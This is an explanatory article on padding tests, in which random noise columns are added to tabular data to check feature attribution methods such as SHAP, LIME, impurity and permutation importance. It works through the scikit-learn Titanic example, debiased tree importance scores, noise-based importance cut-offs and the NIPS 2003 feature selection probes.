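# Adding synthetic noise features to tabular data as a test of explanation methods

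## What a padding test is and what result to expect

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about every case. A further column, the target, holds what a model has to predict. Many models that predict well from tables, such as forests of decision trees and neural networks, are too complicated to read directly. An explanation method works out how much a model's prediction depended on each feature. The number it assigns to a feature is that feature's attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as the narrow task of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. To rank the features of a whole table, researchers usually average the absolute size of those contributions over many rows.

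Four methods matter most for what follows. LIME fits a weighted linear model to a black box's outputs on random points near the case being explained, and uses the linear model's coefficients as attributions. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all possible orders of revealing the features. Impurity importance, which exists only for tree-based models, adds up how much the splits on a feature separate the training labels. Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values between rows.

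These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For a real table, we usually can't look up which explanation is right. A padding test gives part of the answer. The experimenter adds columns of random numbers, called noise features, to the table and measures how the explanations change.

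### The procedure

1. Take a table with n rows and d real features.
2. Append k columns, each holding n independent draws from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The draws depend neither on the target nor on any real feature.
3. Split the rows into a training set and a test set.
4. Either train a model on all d + k columns, or keep a model that was there before the noise and ignores the new columns.
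5. Run the explanation method on the widened rows and record all d + k attributions.
6. Repeat with a larger k, and repeat each k with fresh random seeds.

The run with k = 0 is the baseline for all the others. The practice has no standard name and appears mostly in the experiment sections of papers on other subjects. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) adapted the idea from an image benchmark that pasted noise objects into pictures. It added noise features to the dataset and checked how often SHAP and LIME used them to explain an anomaly. In *SUBPLEX* (2020), domain experts added normally distributed columns to a dataset, trained a neural network on it and inspected the attributions to debug the model. They found the largest attributions to the noise features in cases that followed none of the model's main patterns, and concluded that the model's niche decisions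 should be treated with caution.

### Why add something useless

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), a study of image classifiers, sets out the basic reasoning. Nobody knows how important each feature is to a model, but we can identify features that should not matter and count a false positive whenever an explanation method assigns importance to one. The easiest way to get such features in a table is to add random columns.

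A padding test has a known correct answer only for the added columns. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes the same limit with coding prompts. When a SHAP-style method gave a low attribution to an original part of a prompt, the researchers could not tell whether the method had missed something or the part contributed nothing. They therefore scored only the injected noise and compared the result with a baseline that assigns random attributions between 0 and 1. With tables, too, a method that assigned zero to every feature would pass any test that scores only the noise.

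### Unrelated features and unused features

A noise feature carries no information about the target in the population, whereas an unused feature is one whose value never changes the fitted model's output. Most misreadings of padding tests come from confusing the two. In a finite training set, a column of random numbers will correlate slightly with the target by chance. A flexible model fits this chance correlation along with the signal, so its predictions depend on the noise.

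Two small experiments on simulated data in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) show the difference. The first model was a decision tree with three splits that was trained on five features and used three of them. In every explanation, SHAP gave the two unused features exactly 0, while LIME gave them small non-zero values. The second model was a random forest trained on three informative features and three random ones, and SHAP gave the random features non-zero values in every explanation. Those values were accurate, because the forest's output did depend on the random features.

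The term "padding test" covers two experiments. In a fixed-model test, the experimenter keeps a model f and wraps it so that it accepts the wider rows but ignores the noise: F(x, z) = f(x), where x is the real features and z is the noise features. The correct attribution to every noise feature is then zero, and any other value is an error of the explanation method. In a refit test, the experimenter retrains the model on the widened table, so a nonzero attribution to noise may accurately reflect an overfitted model.

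What one should expect differs by method:

| Method | Noise feature in a fixed-model test | Noise feature in a refit test |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | exactly 0 | above 0 once any split uses it |
| Permutation importance, on test rows | exactly 0 | 0 on average, scattered to both sides |
| Exact Shapley values | exactly 0 | generally non-zero if the output depends on it |
| LIME and sampled Shapley values | near 0, with sampling error | the model's real dependence plus sampling error |

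The middle column shows that some methods cannot fail a fixed-model test. If a tree never splits on a column, that column's impurity importance is zero, and shuffling a column that the model doesn't use changes no predictions. Only methods that approximate, such as LIME or KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression on sampled feature subsets), can fail.

In a refit test, the expected permutation importance of a noise feature on test rows is zero, even if the model depends heavily on that feature. The noise values in those rows are independent of everything else, so shuffling them leaves the joint distribution of the columns, and therefore the expected loss, unchanged. On the training rows, the same feature can score well above zero because the model has fitted chance patterns in those rows. SHAP and permutation importance can thus differ considerably for the same noise feature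 in the same model, and both can be correct.

The noise column's independence also matters for its Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to treat a feature as absent. One fills in reference values regardless of the other features, and the other conditions on the features that remain. The two agree in general only when the features are mutually independent, and conditioning can give a non-zero value to an unused feature that correlates with a used one. A separately drawn random column gets zero either way, as long as the model ignores it.

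Some tests related to the fixed-model test replace trained models with formulas whose effects are known. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) generated 2,000 such formulas, some with unused dummy variables, and drew every feature from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Explanations differed more from the known effects as the number of features and the number and order of interactions increased, though SHAP's stayed closest. The trend with feature count covers features in general, so it does not isolate the effect of the dummy variables.

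If a refit test produces large attributions to the noise columns, the error may be in the model or in the explanation method. Replacing the noise values in some test rows with fresh draws and measuring how much the predictions change can show which. If the predictions hardly change, the error is in the explanation method.

### What "irrelevant" can mean

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and argues that methods should be judged only against the sense they target. A feature is marginally null if it is independent of the target when the other features are ignored. It is conditionally null if it adds no information about the target once all other features are known. It is null in terms of risk if removing it does not change the lowest expected loss achievable within a chosen class of models, and causally null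 if intervening to change its value leaves the distribution of the target unchanged. Functional nullity concerns only the prediction function f, and holds when f never varies with the feature.

A real feature can be null in one of these senses but not in another. For example, if the target is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, each flip alone is independent of the target, so both are marginally null. Neither is conditionally null, because once one flip is known, the other determines the target.

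A noise feature avoids these conflicts because it is independent of the target and the real features jointly. Joint independence matters because each coin in the coin example is independent of the target and of the other coin, but not of the pair. The noise feature is therefore both marginally and conditionally null. It is also causally null, because changing the output of a random number generator does not affect the target. Nor is it needed to minimize risk, provided that the class of models includes versions with the noise value z fixed. The expected loss of any model that uses z is an average over the values of z, so fixing z at some value does at least as well, and the resulting model doesn't need the column.

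No way of drawing the column can guarantee functional nullity in a refit test, because functional nullity depends on the model that training produces. Raskutti and colleagues dealt with this in their simulations by giving the true response function to the methods that explain a prediction function. Each of their ten simulated datasets had 50, 500 or 5,000 rows, with six structured features and twelve independent N(0,1) features that were null in every sense. Impurity importance needed a fitted tree, and the risk-based methods needed models trained on the data, so for those methods the simulation was closer to a refit test.

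### How large chance patterns get

A model can fit the chance correlation between a noise feature and the target. Suppose the two are independent and normal. *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models* (Gong, Zhang and Liu, 2017) shows that their squared sample correlation r² over n rows then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. Its mean is 1/(n − 1). Since the distribution of r is symmetric around zero, this is also the variance of r, so a typical chance correlation with 1,000 rows is about 0.03. The target need not be normal. A column of independent normal draws, once centred, points in a uniformly random direction, so r² has the same distribution for any fixed target that is not constant, including a yes-or-no one.

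With k noise features the largest correlation matters more than the typical one. Two further facts give a bound. The correlation r follows a symmetric beta distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1, and *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) notes that symmetric beta variables are strictly sub-Gaussian. That means that, with σ² the variance of r, the expectation of exp(s·r) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s, just as for a normal variable. The other fact is a theorem on maxima in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). Write M for the largest |r| among the k features. M is the maximum of 2k variables, each r and its negative, so for any s > 0

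exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(s·M)] ≤ 2k · exp(s²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ ln(2k)/s + sσ²/2. The right side is smallest at s = √(2 ln(2k))/σ, and with σ² = 1/(n − 1) the result is

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln(2k)/(n − 1)),

where for all but the smallest tables one can write n for n − 1. The bound comes to:

| Rows | 10 noise features | 100 noise features | 1,000 noise features |
|---|---|---|---|
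| 100 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The number of rows affects the bound far more than the number of noise features. A hundred times as many noise features raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6, while a hundred times as many rows cuts it to a tenth. The bound is also fairly tight. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables grows like √(2 ln k). For 1,000 rows, the actual expectation is about 0.06 with 10 noise features and 0.11 with 1,000.

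A correlation of 0.1 is small, but many real features have correlations no larger than that. *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) observes that with enough columns, a noise feature can correlate with the target more strongly than any real feature. The effective number of rows can also be much lower than the number in the table. A split deep in a decision tree may be based on only 20 rows, and with 10 noise features the bound is then 0.56.

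A combination of noise features can match a target by chance more closely than any single one does. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports 1,000 simulations of tables with 60 rows and 800 or 6,400 independent normal columns. The first column's largest correlation with any other column was higher in the wider tables, and its correlation with the best combination of four columns was higher still. With 6,400 columns, the first column was practically indistinguishable from a combination of four others. When ordinary least squares is fitted to any target using k normal noise features and n rows, with k below n, the expected share of training variance "explained" is k/(n − 1). With 1,000 rows, that is 1 per cent for 10 noise features, 10 per cent for 100 and 50 per cent for 500. The single best of 100 noise features accounts for only about 1 per cent. The main danger to a flexible model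 is therefore the combined effect of many weak chance correlations.

Noise can also make the model use the real features less effectively. In another simulation from *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, two classes of 100 cases each differed in only 10 of 1,000 features. A projection onto two principal components separated the classes well with the first 2 or the first 40 features, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the signal. If the ranking of the real features changes in a refit test, the explanation may again be accurate and the model worse, so every result should be reported with the model's test accuracy.

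### What researchers measure

The most common score is the noise features' share of total attribution, which is the sum of their absolute attributions divided by the sum over all features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) defines the same ratio for groups of pixels, and Raskutti and colleagues use it for null features. The score tends to rise with k, the number of noise features. Suppose the real features' absolute attributions add up to 1 and each noise feature gets 0.001. Each noise feature looks unimportant, but 1,000 of them make up half the total. Taking absolute values adds to this effect, because estimates that scatter evenly around zero still have a positive average size. A useful comparison is the share expected if attributions were assigned at random, which is k/(d + k) for d real features.

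The share can also mislead when its denominator is small or zero. Raskutti and colleagues tested LOCO, which measures how much the loss rises when a feature is left out. Where the real features came in nearly identical pairs, dropping one barely raised the loss, so their scores were about as small as the estimation error on the noise. MinSHAP, a variant of the Shapley value that takes the smallest contribution instead of the average, gave every feature a score of zero in three of the ten simulated settings. The share is then zero divided by zero, while a measure that counted only the noise would give a perfect result.

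Some experiments report the best rank that any noise feature reaches. This measure is easy to understand and catches the error a user would notice, a random column near the top of the list. However, rank doesn't show how much the features' importance scores differ. The best rank also tends to rise as more noise features are added, because each one is another chance for a high score. The largest chance correlation grows for the same reason.

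Kendall's tau compares the ranking of the real features before and after padding. It is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. *MCIR* (2026) reports 1 minus tau over the original features only, in an experiment that adds near-copies of a real feature instead of independent noise. Because this calculation leaves out the added columns, tau can stay at 1 even when the noise features receive most of the attribution. Tau is also coarse when there are few features. Seven features make 21 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.90, whether they are the top two features or two that hardly matter. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) uses a weighted version of tau in a refit test.

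Run-to-run variation is how much attributions change when one repeats the experiment with a new seed. The seed may control the noise draw, the training or the sampling inside the explanation method, and the measured variation means little unless the experimenter varies these separately. Low variation doesn't prove that the attributions are correct, since a method can be wrong in the same way every time.

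Run time depends on how many times a method evaluates the model. If that number is fixed regardless of the table's width, extra columns may add little run time and increase the error instead, so time and error are worth reporting together.

### Why the scale of the noise matters

Drawing noise from N(0,1) makes sense only if the real features have been put on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training rows. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts from the rows at the smallest distance. For two random rows, the expected squared difference in a feature is twice that feature's variance. A standardised feature and a noise feature therefore contribute 2 each, so with 8 real and 92 noise features, the noise makes up 92 per cent of the expected squared distance. But an unscaled price column with a standard deviation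 of 50 contributes 5,000, and the 92 noise features, which contribute 184 in total, add little to the distance. The experimenter would conclude that the model resists noise, when the result came from the units of the price column.

Penalised regression has a similar problem, because a feature with a wide numerical range needs only a small coefficient and so incurs little penalty. Neural networks and LIME's measure of nearness can also be sensitive to scale. Decision trees are largely unaffected, since a split depends only on the order of the values. Standardising the features equalises only their mean and variance, so a yes-or-no feature still has two distinct values, while a normal noise feature has as many as there are rows.

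## One random feature in the Titanic data

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a worked example in the documentation of a widely used Python library for machine learning, adds just two noise features to a real table. The table lists 1,309 passengers of the Titanic, and the target is whether each one survived. Three of the real features are categories (ticket class, sex and port of embarkation) and four are numbers (age, fare and two counts of relatives on board). One noise feature, random_num, holds draws from N(0,1). The other, random_cat, is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability.

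The example codes the categories as integers and fills missing numbers with the column's mean. It then trains a random forest on three quarters of the passengers, which makes it a refit test. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree grows on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw of training rows with replacement, and each split is chosen from only a random subset of the features.

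The forest correctly classifies every training passenger (accuracy 1.000) and 81.4 per cent of the test passengers. The noise helps it fit the training data perfectly. No two passengers share a value of random_num, so a tree can always separate two people with the same class, sex, age and fare when only one of them survived.

Impurity importance ranks random_num among the most important features and random_cat much lower, though still above zero. Permutation importance, averaged over ten shuffles of the test rows, ranks sex and ticket class first and puts both noise features close to zero.

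### Where the importance of a random column comes from

Impurity measures how mixed the labels are in one node of a tree. The usual measure, Gini impurity, is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of passengers in the node who survived. It is 0 when all or none of them survived and 0.5 when half did. The gain from a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their sizes. To compute a feature's impurity importance, the library multiplies the gain of each split on that feature by the share of training rows that reach the node, then adds up the results within each tree. It averages these sums over the trees and rescales them so that the importances of all features sum to 1.

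A node deep in a tree might hold ten passengers, five of whom survived, which gives it an impurity of 0.5. If the two with the lowest values of random_num both survived, splitting them off leaves a pure child of two and a child of eight with three survivors, whose impurity is 0.47. The weighted average is 0.375, so the gain is 0.125, all of it due to chance. This is common, since the bottom two will either both have survived or both have died with probability 4/9. The algorithm also tries the eight other cuts and keeps the best.

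A column with many distinct values offers many such cuts. In a node with n rows, a continuous feature has n − 1 possible cuts, while a feature with K categories has at most 2^(K−1) − 1 ways to split the categories into two groups. That would be three for random_cat, but the integer coding reduces it to two. A bootstrap sample of the 981 training rows contains about 620 different passengers, so random_num has about 619 possible cuts at the top of each tree. No real feature has as many, because many passengers share an age or a fare.

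Li and Melikechi (2026) prove this explanation formally in *Just add noise*. If no feature carries any information about the target, the probability that the first split falls on a continuous feature tends to 1 as the number of rows, n, grows. This happens because n times the best gain stays bounded for a categorical feature, which has a fixed number of possible splits, but grows without limit, though very slowly, for a continuous one. Their proof also shows that in large nodes these lucky splits tend to cut off a tiny fraction of the rows at one end.

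A tree uses only the order of a feature's values, and independent draws from any continuous distribution put the rows in a uniformly random order. Uniform or exponential noise would therefore produce the same kind of forest as normal noise. Continuity does matter, because rounding random_num to three values would remove most of its cuts, and with them most of its advantage over random_cat.

A second property of the score makes the problem worse. The gain from a split is never negative when measured on the rows used to grow the tree, so the gains from lucky splits add up and never cancel. In a fully grown tree every leaf is pure, so the total gain equals the whole impurity at the root. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that this holds even when every feature is noise. The score therefore has to credit some feature for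 the part of the target that no feature can predict.

In a simulation by Li and Melikechi, the target is the sum of a normal feature, a two-valued feature and random error, each with variance 1. The two features matter equally, but their shares of impurity importance tend to 2/3 for the normal feature and 1/3 for the two-valued one. A tree can split on the two-valued feature only once along any path, so the splits that fit the error all use the normal feature and add to its importance.

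Louppe (2018), in *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, objects that impurity importance is provably unbiased if the trees are built totally at random and their depth is limited so that they don't split on noise. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't cover ordinary forests, which search for the best split and by default keep splitting until the leaves are pure.

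### The control runs

The example next computes permutation importance on the training rows, where both noise features rank significantly higher than on the test rows. The forest has therefore fitted chance patterns in the noise.

In the last run, every leaf must hold at least 20 training rows. Training accuracy drops to 0.810 and no longer exceeds test accuracy, which rises to 0.832. That rise is six passengers out of 328, too few to show that the smaller trees predict better. The permutation importance of both noise features falls on both the training and test rows, and the conclusions about the real features still hold.

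The example does not recompute impurity importance for this second forest. Li and colleagues did so in a simulation with 200 rows and five features, only one of which, a binary feature, carried information. As they raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, the impurity importance of the four noise features dropped sharply. They also proved that the expected total importance of all the noise features is at most a constant times d·log(np)/m, where n is the number of rows, p the number of features, d the maximum tree depth and m the minimum leaf size. Doubling the minimum leaf size therefore halves the bound, while doubling the number of features hardly changes it.

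These runs distinguish overfitting in the forest from bias in the importance score. The forest fits the noise, as the training-row shuffles show, and larger leaves reduce this overfitting. Impurity importance is biased as a measure of what predicts survival because it counts gains on the same rows used to choose the splits, which favors features with more possible split points. One can therefore correct the score without changing the forest.

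The example is also a very small test, with one draw of the noise and one train-test split of the passengers. It never trains a random forest without the two noise columns, so it doesn't show whether they lowered the test accuracy or changed the ranking of the real features.

### Scoring the splits on rows the tree has not seen

A bootstrap sample leaves out a little over a third of the rows. These out-of-bag rows are available without extra work and had no influence on the tree. Recomputing the gain of every split on them does not solve the problem, because the recomputed gain is still never negative. Dividing any set of rows lowers the average impurity or leaves it unchanged, so gains that occur by chance still add up.

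Li and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the score. As a row x passes down a tree, the mean label changes at each split on feature k, from the node to the child that the row enters. The sum of these changes is f_k(x). For a single tree, impurity importance equals the average of f_k(x)·y over the rows that grew the tree, where y is the label. Since f_k averages zero over those rows, this is the covariance between the feature's contribution and the label. Li and colleagues take the same average over the out-of-bag rows, where a noise feature's contributions have no connection with the labels, so positive and negative products roughly cancel.

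Zhou and Hooker proposed another correction in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*. Loecher (2020) showed in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* that, for a two-class target, this correction amounts to replacing a node's impurity with p + q − 2pq, where p is the share of positive labels among the rows that grew the tree and q is the share among the out-of-bag rows. This is the probability that two rows, one drawn from each group, have different labels. A split lowers this probability only if the same child has the higher share of positives in both groups.

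Li and colleagues compared the scores on simulated datasets with 1,000 rows and 50 discrete features, the first with two values and the last with 51. Five of the first ten features determined the probability of a positive label, and the other 45 were noise. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a random informative feature outranks a random noise feature. A random ranking gets 0.5.

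| Score | Leaves of 1 row or more | Leaves of 100 rows or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity gain recomputed on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues' covariance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With small leaves, impurity importance ranks the features in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. The simulation is hard by design, because the informative features are among those with the fewest values. The row for permutation importance shows why the Titanic result shouldn't be taken as typical. The simulated labels were so noisy that the forest predicted poorly, so shuffling an informative feature reduced accuracy hardly more than shuffling a random one. In the Titanic data, sex alone is a good predictor of survival.

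A newer fix, by Li and Melikechi, changes the data instead of the score. They add a uniform random number, at most 0.0001 in size, to every value of each categorical feature, which gives all features n − 1 possible cuts. In simulations with 200 rows, 25 continuous features and 25 two-valued features, this raised the AUC of a forest's impurity importance from 0.80 to 0.94 in the simplest setting. Zhou and Hooker's correction reached 0.92.

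They also added a shuffled copy of each column to a Titanic table with 2,207 people and eight features. A selection procedure based on ordinary impurity importance picked an average of 4.0 of the eight useless copies. When they added the tiny random numbers, it picked none. The method evens out the competition between features but does not reduce overfitting. In the example with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, both shares become 1/2 because the two features divide the error equally. With this method, random_cat would score about as high as random_num, not zero.

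Scikit-learn still computes the uncorrected score. Neither its June release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), nor its November notes for the version in development, *Version 1.10* (2026), lists a corrected impurity importance for forests. The development version does let forests split directly on categories without integer codes. A noise feature with 20 categories could then be split in up to 524,287 ways instead of 19, which could well increase its score.

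### SHAP values from an overfitted forest

SHAP's efficient algorithm for trees computes exact Shapley values, so sampling error cannot explain any attribution to noise. Loecher trained a forest on the Titanic data with age, sex, ticket class and a meaningless passenger number. The passenger number received a sizeable average SHAP value. Passenger numbers might carry some hidden information, but the path contributions f_k, which are closely related to SHAP values, gave the same result after Loecher shuffled the numbers.

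Computing SHAP only on out-of-bag rows did not solve the problem. The forest's output depends on the passenger number for those rows too, and averaging absolute values hides the random signs of the contributions. Loecher therefore multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the row's label before averaging, much as in the covariance formula, and the passenger number's importance vanished.

Loecher considers the original values a violation of the axiom that an irrelevant feature must get a value of zero. This seems mistaken, because the axiom applies to features the model doesn't use, and this forest used the passenger number. The weighted version instead measures whether what the forest learned from a feature carries over to new passengers.

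Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, start from the uncertainty in each leaf's prediction. A leaf with N training rows, n of them positive, predicts n/N. If the leaf had m extra rows with unknown labels, its prediction could lie anywhere from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). With two extra rows, a leaf with one passenger, who survived, could predict anything from 0.33 to 1, while a leaf with 20 survivors among 60 passengers would stay between 0.32 and 0.35.

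When a tree's structure is fixed, every SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so uncertainty about those predictions gives an interval for each SHAP value. The user chooses only the total number of imaginary rows, which is two in the main experiments. The "pessimistic" version places these rows where they change the SHAP value most, and the "averaging" version averages over random placements. For forests, the pessimistic version uses an approximation that can make the intervals too wide.

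To reduce the importance of noise, Zhu and colleagues replace each SHAP value with the smallest absolute value in its pessimistic interval, or with zero if the interval contains zero. This most reduces the importance of features whose contributions come from small leaves, which noise features with many values tend to create. The first test used one normally distributed feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 values. Only the two-valued feature was informative, and the correction reduced the importance of the uninformative features with many values.

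The ranking test, which repeated the design with 50 discrete features but used 2,000 rows, gave a weaker result. Ordinary SHAP had an average AUC of 0.82 and the pessimistic version 0.83, and a difference of 0.01 over five repetitions isn't evidence of an improvement. The intervals did better as a measure of stability. On four real datasets, their widths had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 with how much a forest's SHAP values varied when Zhu and colleagues retrained it on resampled rows. They acknowledge that the method doesn't test whether an attribution holds up on unseen data. A SHAP correction that does use out-of-bag rows had the highest AUC in the ranking test, at 0.85.

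## Random features as a cut-off for importance

If a column of random numbers can get a sizeable score, a similar score for a real feature doesn't show that the feature is useful. One can therefore add noise features and use their scores as a cut-off. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues at the bank Capital One did this in *BASED-XAI* (2022), as part of an attempt to make ablation studies on tabular data more trustworthy.

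An ablation study tests an explanation by ranking the features by attribution and replacing their values with uninformative ones. The experimenter starts with the top feature and replaces one more at each step until all are replaced, measuring how well the model predicts after each step. If the ranking is good, performance falls steeply at first and then levels off. The ranking can be global, with one order for the whole table, or local, with a separate order for each row.

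Hameed and colleagues used one simulated dataset and four real ones: Adult (census records), German Credit (loan applicants), Spambase (emails) and Human Activity Recognition (phone sensor readings). They added four N(0,1) features to each. Because these features were part of the dataset, the neural networks were presumably trained on them, which makes this a refit test. They explained the networks with KernelSHAP and two gradient-based methods, Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

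For a global ranking, the cut-off is the rank of the most important noise feature. For local rankings, it is the best average rank that any noise feature achieves:

cut-off = min over j in R of (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢⱼ

Here R is the set of noise features, N is the number of rows, and oᵢⱼ is the rank of feature j in row i, where rank 1 is the most important. Hameed and colleagues draw the cut-off as a vertical line on the ablation plot. They argue that real features beyond the line are probably unimportant, so one shouldn't give much weight to changes in performance there.

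The ablation test includes two other checks. The first is a horizontal line marking the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels. If the ablation curve drops below that line, the replacement values have probably made the rows unlike anything in the model's training data. The second is a curve made by replacing the features in random order. Performance should fall faster than this when the features are replaced in the order given by a good explanation.

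The horizontal line showed that swapping each value for the most distant one available is a bad way to replace values. When Hameed and colleagues did this, performance often dropped sharply, which could be mistaken for a sign of an excellent explanation, but many of the curves fell below the line. The area between the line and the curve, counted only up to the noise cut-off, averaged 0.024 for local explanations, compared with 0.007 when they used the feature's median as the replacement and 0.008 when they used random draws from its training values.

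The position of the cut-off is harder to interpret. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both need reference values to stand in for an absent feature, and Hameed and colleagues suggest that better reference values move the cut-off to the right by making the noise rank lower. Their Spambase results give this some support, since the two sets of reference values that did best against the random order also had the cut-offs furthest to the right. But the noise should rank at the very bottom only if every real feature matters, so a cut-off far to the right would be wrong for a table with many useless features.

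### How often a useless feature passes

Hameed and colleagues reason that the noise features don't correlate with the target and so should have no importance. A network trained on them may still use them, but the cut-off still works if a useless real feature would score like a noise feature. Formally, the useless feature and the m noise features must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the joint distribution of their scores. If no scores tie, each feature is then equally likely to score highest, so the useless feature beats all the noise features with probability 1/(m + 1).

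If a feature must outscore all m noise features to pass, a useless feature that scores like noise has a 1/(m + 1) chance of passing. With four noise features that chance is 20 per cent, so about 10 of 50 useless features would pass. With 99 it is 1 per cent, so an average of 0.5 in 50 would pass. The same reasoning gives a real feature a p-value of (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b is the number of noise features that score at least as high. With four noise features, this p-value can never be lower than 0.2.

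The number of useless features that pass varies widely around the average of 10, because all 50 are compared with the same four noise features. If all 54 are exchangeable, the probability that none of the 50 passes is 4/54, or 7 per cent, and the probability that 20 or more pass is 15 per cent. Even with 99 noise features, the probability that at least one useless feature passes is 50/149, or 34 per cent. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent would take 950 noise features.

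In a refit test, adding that many noise features can change the model that one wants to explain. It also makes weak but useful features more likely to fall below the cut-off. With 1,000 training rows, the largest chance correlation with the target is typically about 0.045 among 4 noise features and 0.085 among 99, so a useful feature with a correlation of 0.06 would usually pass the first cut-off and fail the second.

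Repeating the test with four fresh noise features each time keeps the table narrow, but counting how often a feature beats the noise can mislead. A useless feature's chance correlation with the target comes from the dataset, so it is the same in every run. A useless feature that scores at the 95th percentile of the noise scores will beat all four noise features in 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of runs, while one at the median will do so in only 6 per cent. The average over all percentiles is 20 per cent. Among 50 useless features, two or three will lie above the 95th percentile, and repetition will make them look reliably important. Pooling the noise scores from all the runs is better, since 25 runs give 100 scores for estimating the feature's percentile.

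### When real and random columns are not exchangeable

Real features differ from N(0,1) columns in ways that affect their scores, and the errors can go in either direction.

A forest's impurity importance is biased in favor of continuous noise features over yes-or-no features, as in the Titanic example, so a cut-off set by continuous noise is too strict for features with few values.

Categorical features in a neural network can have the opposite problem. One-hot coding gives the network one column for each possible value, which turns Adult's eight categorical features into about 100 columns. Most of these get little attribution, so noise features outrank many of them. Hameed and colleagues therefore add up the attributions of each categorical feature's columns, which moves the cut-off to the right. This correction is sensible, but it compares a sum over many columns with a single noise column.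 If the errors in K columns were independent and equally large, their sum would typically be √K times as large as one of them. A useless categorical feature with 16 values would then get about four times the attribution of a noise feature.

Correlation is probably the most common reason this cut-off fails. A useless feature that correlates with a useful one can receive part of the useful one's attribution, while an independent random column never does.

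Another weakness of the local version of the rule is that it averages ranks over rows. A feature that ranks first in 5 per cent of the rows and 40th in the rest has an average rank of about 38. It would rank below a noise feature that is 30th in every row, even though it determines some of the predictions. Hameed and colleagues themselves call for a more rigorous way to measure the lower limit of importance.

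### Probes in a feature selection contest

The cut-off is older than SHAP. Researchers in feature selection, the task of deciding which columns a model needs, were already hiding random columns in real tables two decades ago. *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* (Guyon, 2003) describes five datasets for a competition at a machine learning conference. Each contained useless columns called probes, and the contestants did not know which columns were probes.

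| Dataset and task | Real features | Probes | How Guyon made the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene: detect cancer from mass spectra | 7,000 | 3,000 | shuffled columns from uninformative parts of the spectrum |
| Gisette: tell handwritten 4s from 9s | 2,500 | 2,500 | shuffled products of pixel pairs |
| Dexter: find news about corporate acquisitions | 9,947 | 10,053 | random draws that imitate word frequencies |
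| Dorothea: find compounds that bind to thrombin | 50,000 | 50,000 | shuffled columns from the lower-ranked half of the features |
| Madelon: classify simulated points | 20 | 480 | N(0,1) draws, then shifted and rescaled |

The original report and Gisette's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository both list 2,500 of the dataset's 5,000 features as probes, which is 50 per cent. A later paper, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues' *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, gives the share as 30 per cent.

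Only the simulated dataset has normally distributed probes. In Dexter, more than 99 per cent of the real entries are zero, so a contestant could have found N(0,1) columns by looking for columns without zeros. Guyon instead drew the probes from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. About 0.5 per cent of their entries are non-zero. Shuffling doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. For Dorothea, Guyon ranked the features by a score that rewards ones among binding compounds and penalises ones among the others, then shuffled only the lower half to make the probes. As Guyon acknowledges, this favours any contestant who uses the same score.

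Counting the selected probes can also miss useless features, because 2,562 of Dexter's 9,947 real features are zero in every document. A method could select some of these without selecting any probes.

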